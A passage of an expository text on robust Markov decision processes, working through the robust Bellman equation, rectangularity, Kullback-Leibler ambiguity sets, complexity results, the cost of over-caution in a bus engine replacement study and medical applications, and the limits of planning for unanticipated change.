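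$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum. For each action, the planner finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest average future value and scores the action by that average. It then takes the action with the highest score. If every set contains a single distribution, the equation reduces to the ordinary one.

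One can read the equation as a game in which the decision-maker picks an action and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst distribution for the decision-maker. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui state that the order of play does not change the game's value.

Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess at the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess until the values hardly change.

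### A road and a bridge

A traveller wants to reach a goal worth 100, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. The road always takes two steps, so it is worth 100 × 0.9² = 81. The bridge takes one step and succeeds with probability $p$. If the crossing fails, the traveller is back at the start one step later. The value $B$ of always trying the bridge satisfies

$$B = 0.9\,\big[100p + (1-p)B\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{90p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

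Suppose the best estimate of $p$ is 0.6. The as-if rule treats this estimate as exactly true, which makes the bridge worth 84.4, so it selects the bridge. Now suppose $p$ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The robust rule uses the worst case, 0.4, which makes the bridge worth only 78.3, so it selects the road.

Robust value iteration finds this in three passes. It starts with a value of 0 everywhere except at the goal. After the first pass, the bridge looks better, with a value of 36, because the halfway point of the road still has a value of 0. After the second, the road has a value of 81 and the bridge 55.4. On the third, the bridge rises to 79.7, which is the worst-case value of trying it once and then taking the road. This is still below 81, so the values stop changing.

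The two rules then lose the following amounts, compared with the best policy for someone who knows $p$:

| True $p$ | Value of bridge | Value of road | Loss of as-if rule | Loss of robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 78.3 | 81 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 84.4 | 81 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 87.8 | 81 | 0 | 6.8 |

The robust rule achieves at least 81 in every case, as guaranteed. But its largest regret is 6.8, compared with 2.7 for the as-if rule. A maxmin rule maximises only the worst value, so its regret can be high.

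The as-if rule isn't very brittle here either, since it loses only about 3% of the attainable value at $p = 0.4$. If $p$ could fall to 0.1, the bridge would be worth 47.4 and the as-if rule would lose 33.6, or more than 40%. Planning for the worst case is valuable when the bad end of the range would cause a large loss like this.

### Why the repetition converges

Ordinary value iteration works because each pass is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Iyengar gave a short proof of a less obvious result, that each pass is still a contraction when the distribution can differ from one guess to the next.

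Suppose two planners start from different guesses, $U$ and $V$, which differ by at most $d$ in any state. Take one action in one state, and let $q$ be the worst distribution for the planner who holds $V$. Averaged under $q$, the values in $U$ come out at most $d$ higher than those in $V$. The worst-case average of $U$ can't be higher than its average under $q$, so it is at most $d$ above the worst-case average of $V$. Swapping the planners gives the same limit in the other direction. Discounting shrinks the gap to $\gamma d$, and taking the best action cannot widen it again. If $L$ stands for one pass of the procedure, then

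$$\max_s |LU(s) - LV(s)| \;\le\; \gamma\, \max_s |U(s) - V(s)| .$$

The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the procedure approaches it from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its size.

Iyengar timed the method on randomly generated problems. With 500 states and 10 actions, the robust and ordinary versions both needed about 150 passes, and the robust version took a little under twice as long. With 2,000 states, the robust version took almost five times as long, about 650 seconds compared with 136. The added time is more than Nilim and El Ghaoui's phrase "practically no extra computing cost" suggests, but it is hardly prohibitive.

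### Rectangularity

The contraction argument shows that the equation has one solution. For that solution to be the worst-case value of a policy under the probabilities the designer had in mind, the ambiguity also has to be rectangular, which means that the worst distribution can be chosen for each state and action without restricting the choice for any other.

Suppose the traveller must cross two bridges in a row, and the wind leaves ice on exactly one of them. A clear bridge succeeds with probability 0.8 and an icy one with probability 0.4. The chance of crossing both at the first attempt is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, whichever bridge is icy. The robust Bellman equation works backwards one state at a time and uses the icy probability at each bridge. This gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which would require ice on both bridges. To avoid this, the calculation at the first bridge would have to take into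 account the condition assumed at the second, which a table with one value per state does not record.

Iyengar gives an example based on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces after one step whether it is green, and reveals its colour after two. The chance of red is one third however many balls are blue. Rectangularity, however, allows the worst case to assume a different number of blue balls at each step. If there are no blue balls, the chance that the ball isn't green is one third. If there are 60, the chance that a ball that isn't green is red is also one third. Multiplying the two gives a worst-case chance of red of one ninth, which no single urn could produce.

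Rectangularity also lets nature pick a new distribution every time the traveller returns to the same state, whereas a real bridge probably has one success rate that the traveller doesn't know. Iyengar proved that this difference doesn't affect the worst-case value of a stationary policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, because nature does best by keeping the same distribution. It can matter if the traveller learns from experience. Iyengar's rule of thumb is to compare how quickly conditions change with how quickly the traveller returns. On a road network, conditions may well have changed by the time a driver comes back to a junction, so independent choices are reasonable. In a data network, packets return so quickly that the unknown delays are probably still the same.

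Analysts often assume rectangularity where they know it is false. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) assumes it to keep a bus engine replacement problem tractable, even though the same unknown distribution of mileage applies in every state.

### Reducing the worst case to one number

Each pass of robust value iteration solves the inner minimization for every state and action. With a thousand possible next states, each minimization is over a thousand probabilities, so its difficulty depends heavily on the shape of the set of allowed probabilities.

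The set that Iyengar recommends, and that Nilim and El Ghaoui had introduced, contains the distributions that lie close to the estimate $q$ as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \ln \frac{p(s')}{q(s')} .$$

The divergence is zero when $p = q$ and grows as the data make $p$ harder to believe. The set contains every $p$ with $D(p\,\|\,q) \le t$. Statistics supplies the radius $t$. If the estimate comes from $n$ observations with $k$ possible outcomes, then for large $n$ the set contains the true distribution with probability $\omega$ when

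$$t = \frac{F^{-1}_{k-1}(\omega)}{2n},$$

where $F_{k-1}$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

To find the worst member of the set, attach a price $\theta$ to divergence and solve the problem that results. The worst distribution turns out to have the form

$$p(s') \propto q(s')\, e^{-V(s')/\theta},$$

which takes the estimate and shifts probability towards next states with low values. A small $\theta$ shifts a lot of it and a large $\theta$ very little. Once $\theta$ is known, so are all thousand probabilities, and the inner problem becomes

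$$\min_{p:\,D(p\|q)\le t} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') \;=\; \max_{\theta \ge 0}\Big\{ -\theta t - \theta \ln \sum_{s'} q(s')\, e^{-V(s')/\theta} \Big\}.$$

The right-hand side has a single unknown and a single peak. A computer can find the peak by bisection, halving the interval that contains it until the interval is small enough.

For the bridge, $q$ gives success a probability of 0.6. A radius of $t = 0.081$ allows $p$ to go down to 0.4 and up to 0.79. With values of 100 at the goal and 81 at the start, the peak is at $\theta = 23.4$ and the worst-case average is 88.6. That equals 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 81, as it should. (With only two outcomes the reduction saves no work, but the calculation would look the same with a thousand.)

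The formula for the radius also shows how the robust rule depends on the amount of data. The bridge beats the road if $p$ is above 9/19, or about 0.474. After 15 successes in 25 attempts, the lower end of the 95% set is about 0.405, and the robust rule takes the road. After 60 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate is still 0.6, but the lower end is about 0.503, and the robust rule takes the bridge. At this success rate, the rule switches from the road to the bridge at about 60 attempts.

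Intervals are an even simpler choice. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method for finding the worst case. It gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the rest, starting with the worst state and filling each one up to its limit. Suppose a delivery ends in a fall (worth 0) with probability 0.05 to 0.25, late (65) with probability 0.05 to 0.3, and on time (100) with probability 0.5 to 0.9. The lower limits add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, 0.2 goes to falls and 0.2 to late deliveries, so the worst-case average is 66.25.

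### How hard the problem is to solve

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proposed deriving a confidence region for the unknown parameters from the observed history and finding the policy with the best worst case over that region. Without rectangularity, this problem is in general NP-hard, which means that every known method takes impractically long on some large instances, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists. Suilen and colleagues, summarising the 2013 results, report that even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, and that the best policy may need to remember its history and choose actions at random.

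The usual reply is to relax rectangularity only partly. Under s-rectangularity, nature's choices in different states are still independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The problem stays tractable if the sets are convex, though the best policy may now have to randomise. An example by Suilen and colleagues helps to explain why. In it, any change in one unknown number that helps action $a$ hurts action $b$ by the same amount. If nature sees the action before choosing the number, the decision-maker gets 55 whichever action it takes. If nature has to choose without seeing the action, the decision-maker can get 75 by tossing a coin between the two. The ice on the two bridges would still violate s-rectangularity, because it links different states.

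For fully rectangular problems, results from 2026 have settled most of the open questions about exact solutions when the discount factor is fixed. The strongest kind of guarantee is that an algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of states, actions and constraints but not on how many digits the probabilities have.

- In January, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, proved this for sets in which each probability may differ from its estimate by a fixed amount. An earlier paper had claimed a weaker bound without proof. Asadi and colleagues showed that the claim did not follow from the result it relied on, since translating such a problem into a game can create exponentially many moves.
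- In April, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gave a polynomial algorithm for any convex set with flat sides. It wasn't strongly polynomial, because it relied on linear programming, for which no such algorithm was known.
- In October, Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that one linear program of moderate size can represent the whole robust problem exactly. Iyengar had found that the obvious linear program fails, because the minimum makes the problem non-convex. Zhong and Ye's program instead encodes the successive steps of an algorithm that is known to reach the answer.

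Zhong and Ye's program takes strongly polynomial time to build, so any strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming also yields one for every flat-sided rectangular problem with a fixed discount factor. Zhong and Ye proved strongly polynomial bounds directly for several common kinds of set, including intervals. These results don't cover Kullback-Leibler sets, which have curved sides, but bisection already solves them to any accuracy needed.

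Zhong and Ye showed that under s-rectangularity, a problem whose inputs are all rational can have an irrational solution, so no linear program with rational coefficients can represent it. All of these algorithms need a list of the states, so none of them helps with the curse of dimensionality. For larger problems, researchers train neural networks against simulated worst cases and give up the guarantee.

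### Too much caution

Practitioners complain most often that planning for the worst case wastes opportunities. It assumes that conditions will be as bad as possible for whatever plan is chosen, but the wind, for example, doesn't depend on a drone's flight plan. In the bridge example, the robust rule gives up as much as 6.8 to avoid a loss of 2.7.

One empirical reply comes from Iyengar, who generated random problems about when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the as-if policy when the estimates were right, but about two and a half times as much under the worst distribution in the set. Iyengar suggested that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The second comparison is biased toward the robust policy because it uses the conditions that policy was optimised for.

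*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) provides better evidence, from a test that favours neither side. The researchers chose portfolios of ten assets using 300 months of past returns. An exact method that trusted the data had a chance of losing money that was at best 2–3% lower than that of two of the three robust methods. When the researchers altered each return at random by up to 1%, the exact method's chance of a loss rose by as much as 5–6%. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust method always beat it. The test involved a single choice rather than a sequence, but it suggests that moderate caution can sacrifice little performance.

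Bertsimas and colleagues also recommend a budget of uncertainty, which allows some quantities to take bad values but not all of them at once. This is the most natural way to reduce excessive caution, and it works well for one-off decisions. In a Markov decision process, though, a budget shared between states would lead to the computational problem because it would break rectangularity. Bad values in one state would leave less of the budget for the others.

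Another option is to give the best case some weight. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic*, score each action by

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{worst case} + \alpha\times\text{best case},$$

a rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. With $\alpha = 0$ this is maxmin. For the bridge, $\alpha = 0.3$ is already enough to make the traveller take it. In a simulated sailing task with highly unpredictable outcomes, Beard and colleagues found that robust planning could fail and that a more optimistic setting did better. Their planner could collect only a limited number of samples from a simulator, so avoiding whatever it knew little about could keep it away from the goal. The drawback is that somebody has to pick $\alpha$, and with any value above zero the guarantee is gone.

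A simpler choice is to try the bridge once and take the road if that fails. This is worth $72.9 + 17.1p$, or 79.7, 83.2 and 86.6 at the three values of $p$. Its maximum regret over the range is about 1.4, much lower than that of either of the other rules. It is not the maxmin choice because its worst case is 1.3 below the road's. A designer who cares about regret should probably include it in the objective rather than rely on a worst-case rule to limit it.

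### Ties between robust policies

Sometimes many policies have the same worst case, and the robust Bellman equation does not distinguish between them. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states. The first state gives no reward and the second gives a reward of 1 per step. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, so neither action ever reaches the second state and every policy has a value of 0. Every policy is therefore an optimal robust policy, including the one that always takes the action with half the chance of success. At $\xi = 0.25$ and a discount factor of 0.9, that policy has a value of 2.9 and the better one has a value of 4.5.

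The building with no way through has the same flaw, since every robot gets the same worst score there. Abate and colleagues fix it by choosing a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set and better under at least one. They prove that a policy meeting both requirements always exists when the set is s-rectangular, and they find it with little more computation than robust value iteration needs.

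The best-effort rule seems worth using, since it doesn't worsen the worst case. But it only breaks ties. At $p = 0.4$ the road is strictly better than the bridge, so the rule still selects the road and loses 6.8 when $p$ is 0.8.

### Choosing the set

The resulting policy depends on the ambiguity set, and researchers disagree about what shape that set should have. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and make policies very conservative. Iyengar advises against sets that limit the error in each probability separately, because they have no basis in statistical theory. Asadi and colleagues defend these sets as simple and easy to interpret, and say they arise naturally when probabilities are estimated from samples.

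The size of the set of probabilities is even harder to choose. After 25 attempts at the bridge, the robust rule takes the road at 95% confidence and the bridge at anything below about 80%, and nothing about the bridge determines which level is right. Blesch and Eisenhauer suggest testing the confidence levels before seeing any data. They would work out how the rule performs on average at each level, for every possible value of the true probabilities, and then compare the levels by their worst result, largest regret or overall average.

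They illustrate this with a person who draws 50 balls from an urn and guesses the share of black balls in it. The guess is a weighted average of the sample share and one half, and the penalty is the squared error. A weight of about 0.87 on the sample share gives the best worst case, while about 0.96 gives the best average if all shares are equally likely. Even under the most cautious criterion, the guess moves only modestly away from the sample share.

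The largest possible set may not give the best worst case. If the bridge never works, all 25 attempts will fail, and the as-if rule will already choose the road. Since the data protect against the most extreme possibilities, a set that includes all of them can add unnecessary caution.

For brittleness, the main weakness of sets built from data is that they cover estimation errors but not changes in the world. After 10,000 attempts with 6,000 successes, the 95% set runs only from about 0.59 to 0.61, so the robust rule takes the bridge, as the as-if rule does. If a flood then lowers $p$ to 0.3, the bridge is worth 73 and both rules lose 8. More data shrinks the set without making a flood less likely. A designer who worries about floods has to widen the set by judgement, and past crossings give little guidance on how far. Even then the set covers only the bridge, so a cautious traveller who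 takes the road will get stuck if a landslide closes it.

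## What ignoring ambiguity costs: a calculation on bus engine replacement

The bridge and road examples used made-up numbers. Blesch and Eisenhauer used a city bus company's maintenance records to see what the as-if rule loses on a more realistic problem. In their main test, the rule did 14% worse than its owner would have expected, but hardly any of that shortfall was regret.

### Harold Zurcher's engines

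Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Each month, he could do routine maintenance on a bus or replace its engine with a rebuilt one. Maintenance gets more expensive as mileage rises, while replacing the engine is expensive but resets the mileage to zero. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) uses Zurcher's records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 to infer the costs that would make his decisions optimal.

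Blesch and Eisenhauer instead took the costs as given and asked what a manager should do if past readings are the only evidence about future mileage. They used one group of 37 buses, with 4,292 monthly observations, and divided mileage into 78 bins of 5,000 miles. A bus stayed in its bin in about 39% of months, moved up one bin in about 60%, and moved up further in 1.2%. On average, a bus moved up about 0.62 bins, or 3,100 miles, a month. The manager also sees other signs of wear, which the model treats as random, so a rule gives a probability of maintaining the engine at each mileage.

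The calculation combines real mileage data with hypothetical costs. Under Rust's cost estimates, most decisions would have depended on the other signs of wear, and ambiguity about mileage would have had little effect. Blesch and Eisenhauer therefore raised the cost of a replacement from about 10 to 50 and the monthly maintenance cost of each extra mileage bin from 0.0023 to 0.4, which made mileage about 35 times as expensive relative to a new engine. Zurcher replaced engines in this group after 257,000 miles on average, whereas the as-if rule replaces the first engine at 60,000 miles in one simulated example. In Zurcher's actual problem, ignoring ambiguity about mileage probably cost next to nothing.

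### Why the cautious manager keeps the old engine

Blesch and Eisenhauer built Kullback-Leibler sets of the kind Iyengar recommends. With three possible outcomes, the formula for the radius $t$ at confidence level $\omega$ with $n$ observations simplifies to

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-\omega)}{n}.$$

The calculation uses $n = 55$, the average number of observations per bin. At $\omega = 0$ the set contains only the estimate, which gives the as-if rule. At $\omega = 0.95$ the set's radius is about 0.054. For a bus with 75,000 miles, the chance of a jump of 10,000 miles or more is 1.2% under the estimate and 2.5% under the worst distribution in that set.

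At that mileage, the as-if rule maintains the engine with probability 25%. The robust rule does so with probability 33% at 50% confidence and 43% at 95% confidence. The robust rule keeps an old engine for longer because the worst case here is heavy use, and a heavily used bus wears out its new engine sooner, which makes replacement less worthwhile.

A rough formula makes this easier to see. Suppose the manager replaces every engine at $X$ bins and the bus moves up $m$ bins a month. An engine then lasts $X/m$ months and maintenance averages $0.4 \times X/2$, so

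$$\text{monthly cost} \approx \frac{50m}{X} + 0.2X ,$$

which is lowest at $X = \sqrt{250m}$. With the estimated 0.62 bins a month, the best replacement point is 12.45 bins, or about 62,000 miles. In the worst case of the 95% set, $m$ is about 0.79 and the best point is 14.05 bins, or about 70,000 miles.

### Fourteen percent worse than expected

Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months. When the worst distribution in the 95% set governed mileage, the as-if rule performed about 14% worse than it would have if the estimates had been right. That is a drop from the home score, not regret, which the rough formula can estimate:

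| Monthly cost | Estimate is right ($m = 0.62$) | Worst case is true ($m = 0.79$) |
|---|---|---|
| As-if rule (replace at 62,000 miles) | 4.98 | 5.66 |
| Robust rule (replace at 70,000 miles) | 5.02 | 5.62 |

The as-if rule's cost rises from 4.98 to 5.66. This increase of about 14% matches the formula's result, even though the formula leaves out the other signs of wear. Nearly all of the increase comes from buses wearing out their engines faster, which no replacement rule can prevent. A manager who knew the true distribution would still pay 5.62, so the as-if rule's regret is about 0.04, less than 1% of the cost.

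The robust rule loses about the same 0.04 when the estimate is right, which helps explain why the as-if rule did better when the error was moderate. In the simulations, the 95% rule outperformed the as-if rule only when the true distribution was at least as bad as the worst case of a 50% set. For the 50% rule, the threshold was the worst case of a set of about 20%.

Even this comparison favours the robust rules, because it includes only errors in the direction they are designed to handle. If the buses instead ran 0.45 bins a month, as far below the estimate as 0.79 is above it, the formula would give the robust rule a regret of 0.17 and the as-if rule 0.05.

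The size of the sets is also questionable. Blesch and Eisenhauer pooled all 4,292 observations to estimate a single distribution, but sized each set as if it were based on only 55. Using all 4,292 would give a radius of about 0.0007 at 95% confidence and a worst case of about 0.64 bins a month. The two rules would then replace engines within about 1,000 miles of each other, and the as-if rule would cost less than 2% more than expected. The published 14% applies to a manager who has to learn about each mileage bin separately, and Zurcher had much better information than such a manager would.

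### Choosing the confidence level before seeing any data

These results are based on one sample. To compare confidence levels in advance, Blesch and Eisenhauer laid a grid over the possible distributions of monthly mileage, in steps of 0.1. At each grid point they drew 100 samples of 55 readings, computed the rule each confidence level produced from each sample, and simulated how well that rule performed under the true distribution.

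No level was best everywhere, so the answer depends on how one combines the results:

| Criterion | What it selects | Best confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The highest performance under the least favourable distribution | 0.36 |
| Minimax regret | The smallest maximum regret | 0.1 |
| Subjective Bayes, uniform prior | The highest average, with all distributions equally likely | 0 (the as-if rule) |

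None of these is anywhere near the conventional 95%. Under maximin, the as-if rule came last.

The criteria disagree because they give weight to different distributions. At any replacement mileage, costs are highest when buses run the most, so maximin in effect compares the rules under heavy use and leaves out whatever a cautious rule wastes on lightly used buses. Minimax regret first subtracts what a manager who knew the true distribution would have paid. This removes the unavoidable cost of heavy use, so waste under light use counts and the best level falls to 0.1. The Bayesian criterion averages over all the distributions. When Blesch and Eisenhauer compared the 0.1 rule with the as-if rule, the robust rule did very well where monthly mileage increases of one bin were common and larger ones were rare. The as-if rule did better everywhere else, which was enough to put it ahead on a plain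 average.

In the urn example, maximin and minimax regret select the same rule, because a perfect guess earns the same payment whatever the urn contains. Even with perfect knowledge of mileage, a heavily used bus costs more than a lightly used one, so the two criteria select different rules for buses.

Minimax regret seems the best of the three for judging brittleness, which rests on regret. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from data of unknown quality, also argues for it over maximin. Maximin is trivial there, whereas minimax regret penalises a decision-maker who ignores data that might have been very informative.

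The Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior. Under a uniform prior, the expected share of months with jumps of 10,000 miles or more is one third. In Rust's eight groups of buses, the estimated share was never above 1.4%. A prior based on those groups would give most of its weight to distributions with very few big jumps, close to those where the 0.1 rule did well, and might reverse the result. It is also hard to tell how much the choice of level matters, because Blesch and Eisenhauer rescaled minimum performance to run from zero to one.

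### Errors outside the set

The calculation covers errors in estimating how much the buses run, and in it the manager's environment never changes after the data are collected. Madison's environment changed in 1979, when the company bought new buses and moved its 1972 and 1974 models to charter work and quieter routes. Readings from before 1979 could not have revealed this change. It also meant lighter use, so engines should be replaced at a lower mileage, but the robust rule replaces them at a higher one.

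Blesch and Eisenhauer also imposed rectangularity, although the uncertainty about mileage is shared across states. They warn that ignoring such links worsens the trade-off between protection and ordinary performance. The harm may be small in this problem, since the worst-case distributions they found were nearly the same at every mileage.

The manager in this calculation knows the costs exactly, which a real one would not. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) re-estimated Rust's model without assuming that the manager makes an average of one decision a month. The estimated decision rates were quite different from one a month. Fixing them at one had lowered the estimated cost of mileage, because the model still had to fit the observed replacement dates. An ambiguity set over mileage would not cover that mistake. Data errors seem less important.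 *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, a replication, found discrepancies in how researchers had processed the bus data, but correcting them changed the estimates only modestly.

### Calibrating robustness in medicine

*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also bases the level of robustness on its consequences. For each level, it estimates how often the truth will fall outside the set and how much regret the decision will have. The decision-maker uses these estimates to choose a level instead of defaulting to 5%. Choosing the level that looks best tends to make its estimates too optimistic, so the method recalculates them on held-back data.

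*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) compared five levels of robustness in choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The mildest level gave about the same average result as the non-robust policy. Most of the robust policies did better in bad scenarios, though a large robustness setting made the policy too cautious. Each dose was a single decision, so errors could not build up over time as they can in bus engine replacement.

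Lung cancer screening involves a sequence of decisions. In *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems*, Li, Toumazis and Xiang (2026) computed yearly screening policies for heavy smokers from age 50. They tried 15 sizes of ambiguity set and tested each policy on 300 randomly altered versions of the disease model. The best radius was 1.70, measured by adding up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The maximum is 2, so the worst case could move up to 85% of the probability from some outcomes to others. A set that wide no longer describes what the evidence makes plausible. It seems to serve more as a way to increase screening, since the robust policy ordered more scans, found more early cancers and raised more false alarms. The gain was 0.039 years of healthy life per woman and 0.049 per man, or between two and three weeks.

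Ignoring ambiguity did far more harm in a simulation of prostate cancer treatment. Some doctors pause the drug abiraterone when a tumour responds, so that the surviving drug-sensitive cells limit the growth of resistant ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to time these pauses, using a model fitted to 32 patients. They trained one policy with the two key parameters, the strength of competition between cells and the cells' growth rate, fixed at their estimated values. In simulations using those values, it kept the disease from progressing for 50.4 months on average.

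Xie and colleagues then let the parameters vary at random from month to month. The non-robust policy's average fell to 45.7 months, a drop of less than five. But the variations happened to make the disease slightly easier to control, and policies trained for robustness improved to about 53 months. The non-robust policy's regret was therefore at least 7.7 months, well above the drop in its score, whereas with the buses the drop had greatly overstated the regret. When the original estimates were exactly right, the robust policies averaged only about two months less than the non-robust one.

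Part of that gain may come from practice on varied patients. The robust policies trained both on varying parameters and against an adversary that chose the parameters in some months, so comparing them with the non-robust policy does not separate the two effects. The share of months given to the adversary sets the level of robustness. A share of 10% worked best when the test conditions were mild, and 50% when they were severe. Xie and colleagues suggest matching the share to the shifts expected in use, which is a matter of judgement.

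## What theory says about changes nobody anticipated

An ambiguity set protects a policy only against the probabilities it contains, and past data may contain no sign of a coming change, as with Madison's bus routes in 1979. Some theorists blame this problem on the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning and look to biological evolution for a better approach. Others have worked out what an agent would have to know to do well across a wide range of changes.

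### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich sorted methods for robust AI by whether they address known unknowns or unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are parts of the world that a model represents but whose values are uncertain. The methods for handling them mostly optimise against an imaginary adversary, as in the robust Bellman equation.

One such method maximizes the average reward over the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth, instead of over all outcomes. In Dietterich's illustration, this raised the worst-tenth average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up many of the highest rewards. Dietterich cites a proof that the policy this method finds is also the best one against an adversary who can multiply the transition probabilities, if the product of the multipliers along any sequence of states is at most 10. The method therefore protects against some errors in the model as well as against bad luck.

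This protection doesn't extend to events that have zero probability in the model, because ten times zero is zero. If the delivery robot's model assigns zero probability to a builder removing the ramp, the adversary cannot remove it. Kullback-Leibler sets have the same limit, since the divergence is infinite for any distribution that assigns positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the estimate. A designer can add a missing ramp to the model by hand only if they have thought of that possibility.

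Dietterich's suggestions for unknown unknowns include detecting when the model has failed, using causal models and keeping several different methods available. Detection turned out to be hard. Dietterich's group trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups, and it assigned every image to one of them, even images of leaves or twigs. When the researchers had it reject images it was unsure about, it still rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. In another test, a separate detector had to tell the letters A and B from the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones.

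Those results are from 2017, but even a perfect detector would only flag an unfamiliar situation, not decide how to respond to it. MYCIN could leave an unfamiliar bacterium to the physician, but a robot halfway up a ramp still needs a sensible next action.

### Training that removes the safety margin

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning exclude unknown unknowns. The standard model has fixed transition probabilities, and most versions don't distinguish the training environment from the one where people will use the policy. Discounting makes distant consequences almost irrelevant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster 459 steps away gets less than 1% of its full weight. Training also divides experience into separate episodes, so a robot that finishes each delivery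 a little faster by wearing out its motors looks better in every episode, even though the wear carries over to the next.

Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that someone must still specify in advance how the environment might vary. For example, a designer has to choose the intervals around uncertain transition probabilities, or the collection of tasks used in meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks.

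They also claim that training an agent hard on anticipated cases can make it more fragile in others. One of their examples is an airliner that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination, which normally saves a little money but is disastrous when something goes wrong.

The delivery robot example shows how training could produce this. Suppose carrying a spare battery slows the robot down, reducing the reward for a delivery from 100 to 98, and no delivery in training needs the spare. Training for the highest average reward will teach the robot to leave the spare behind. If a burst pipe later forces a long detour, the fully trained robot will run out of power and earn nothing, while a half-trained one that still carried the spare would earn 98.

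This happens only because carrying the spare has a drawback and no training case requires it. If the designers had included frequent long detours for some other reason, the robot would have learned to carry the spare, which would also have helped with the burst pipe. Training on anticipated cases can therefore also protect against unanticipated ones. Lehman and colleagues claim only that such training may increase fragility, which seems right.

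### Evolution as a model

Lehman and colleagues call the standard approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect problems, add others they imagine might arise, train a single policy until it stops improving, then release it into a changing world. The alternative is "diversify-and-filter", in which a process keeps producing varied solutions and later events eliminate the ones that fail. Lehman and colleagues see evolution, science and market competition as examples of this second approach.

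They attribute the robustness of evolution to four things working together. Lineages have to survive over very long periods, which eliminates fragile ones. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, each in effect a bet about the future. Every new adaptation creates new problems for other species. Evolution can also change any part of an organism, including how it learns. Their main example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and outcompeted native species in waters that were new to it.

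Holland had much the same idea on a smaller scale, with competing rules in place of species. His concept of perpetual novelty is close to the open world that Lehman and colleagues describe. But a classifier system searches a much narrower space than evolution does, because the designer fixes its detectors and learning procedure, whereas evolution can produce new senses and new ways of learning.

Diversity lowers average earnings before a change, and it helps more with recovery than with the initial loss. Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots. If all of them take the unpolished ramp, they earn an average of 90 per delivery. If ten take the corridor instead, the average falls to 87.5. When a builder removes the ramp, the uniform fleet earns nothing and the mixed fleet averages 6.5. The mixed fleet has still lost more than 90% of its earnings, but the company can now raise the average to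 65 by copying the ten robots that work. If a landslide closes both routes, diversity doesn't help because there are no working robots to copy.

The biological evidence is also weaker than it looks. People noticed the zebra mussels because they thrived, but species that arrived in ballast tanks and died left little trace. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years and then went extinct. Evolution continues after such losses because other species survive, but a hospital or an airline cannot test its policies by letting most of them fail. *Diversify-and-filter* would have to do much of its filtering in simulation, where somebody again has to decide which events are possible.

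### Can a designer put a probability on everything?

The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues quote his proposal to treat people as if they assigned a probability to "every conceivable event", and reply that some events are not conceivable in advance. For example, a caveman had no basis for estimating the year in which someone would invent the graphics chip.

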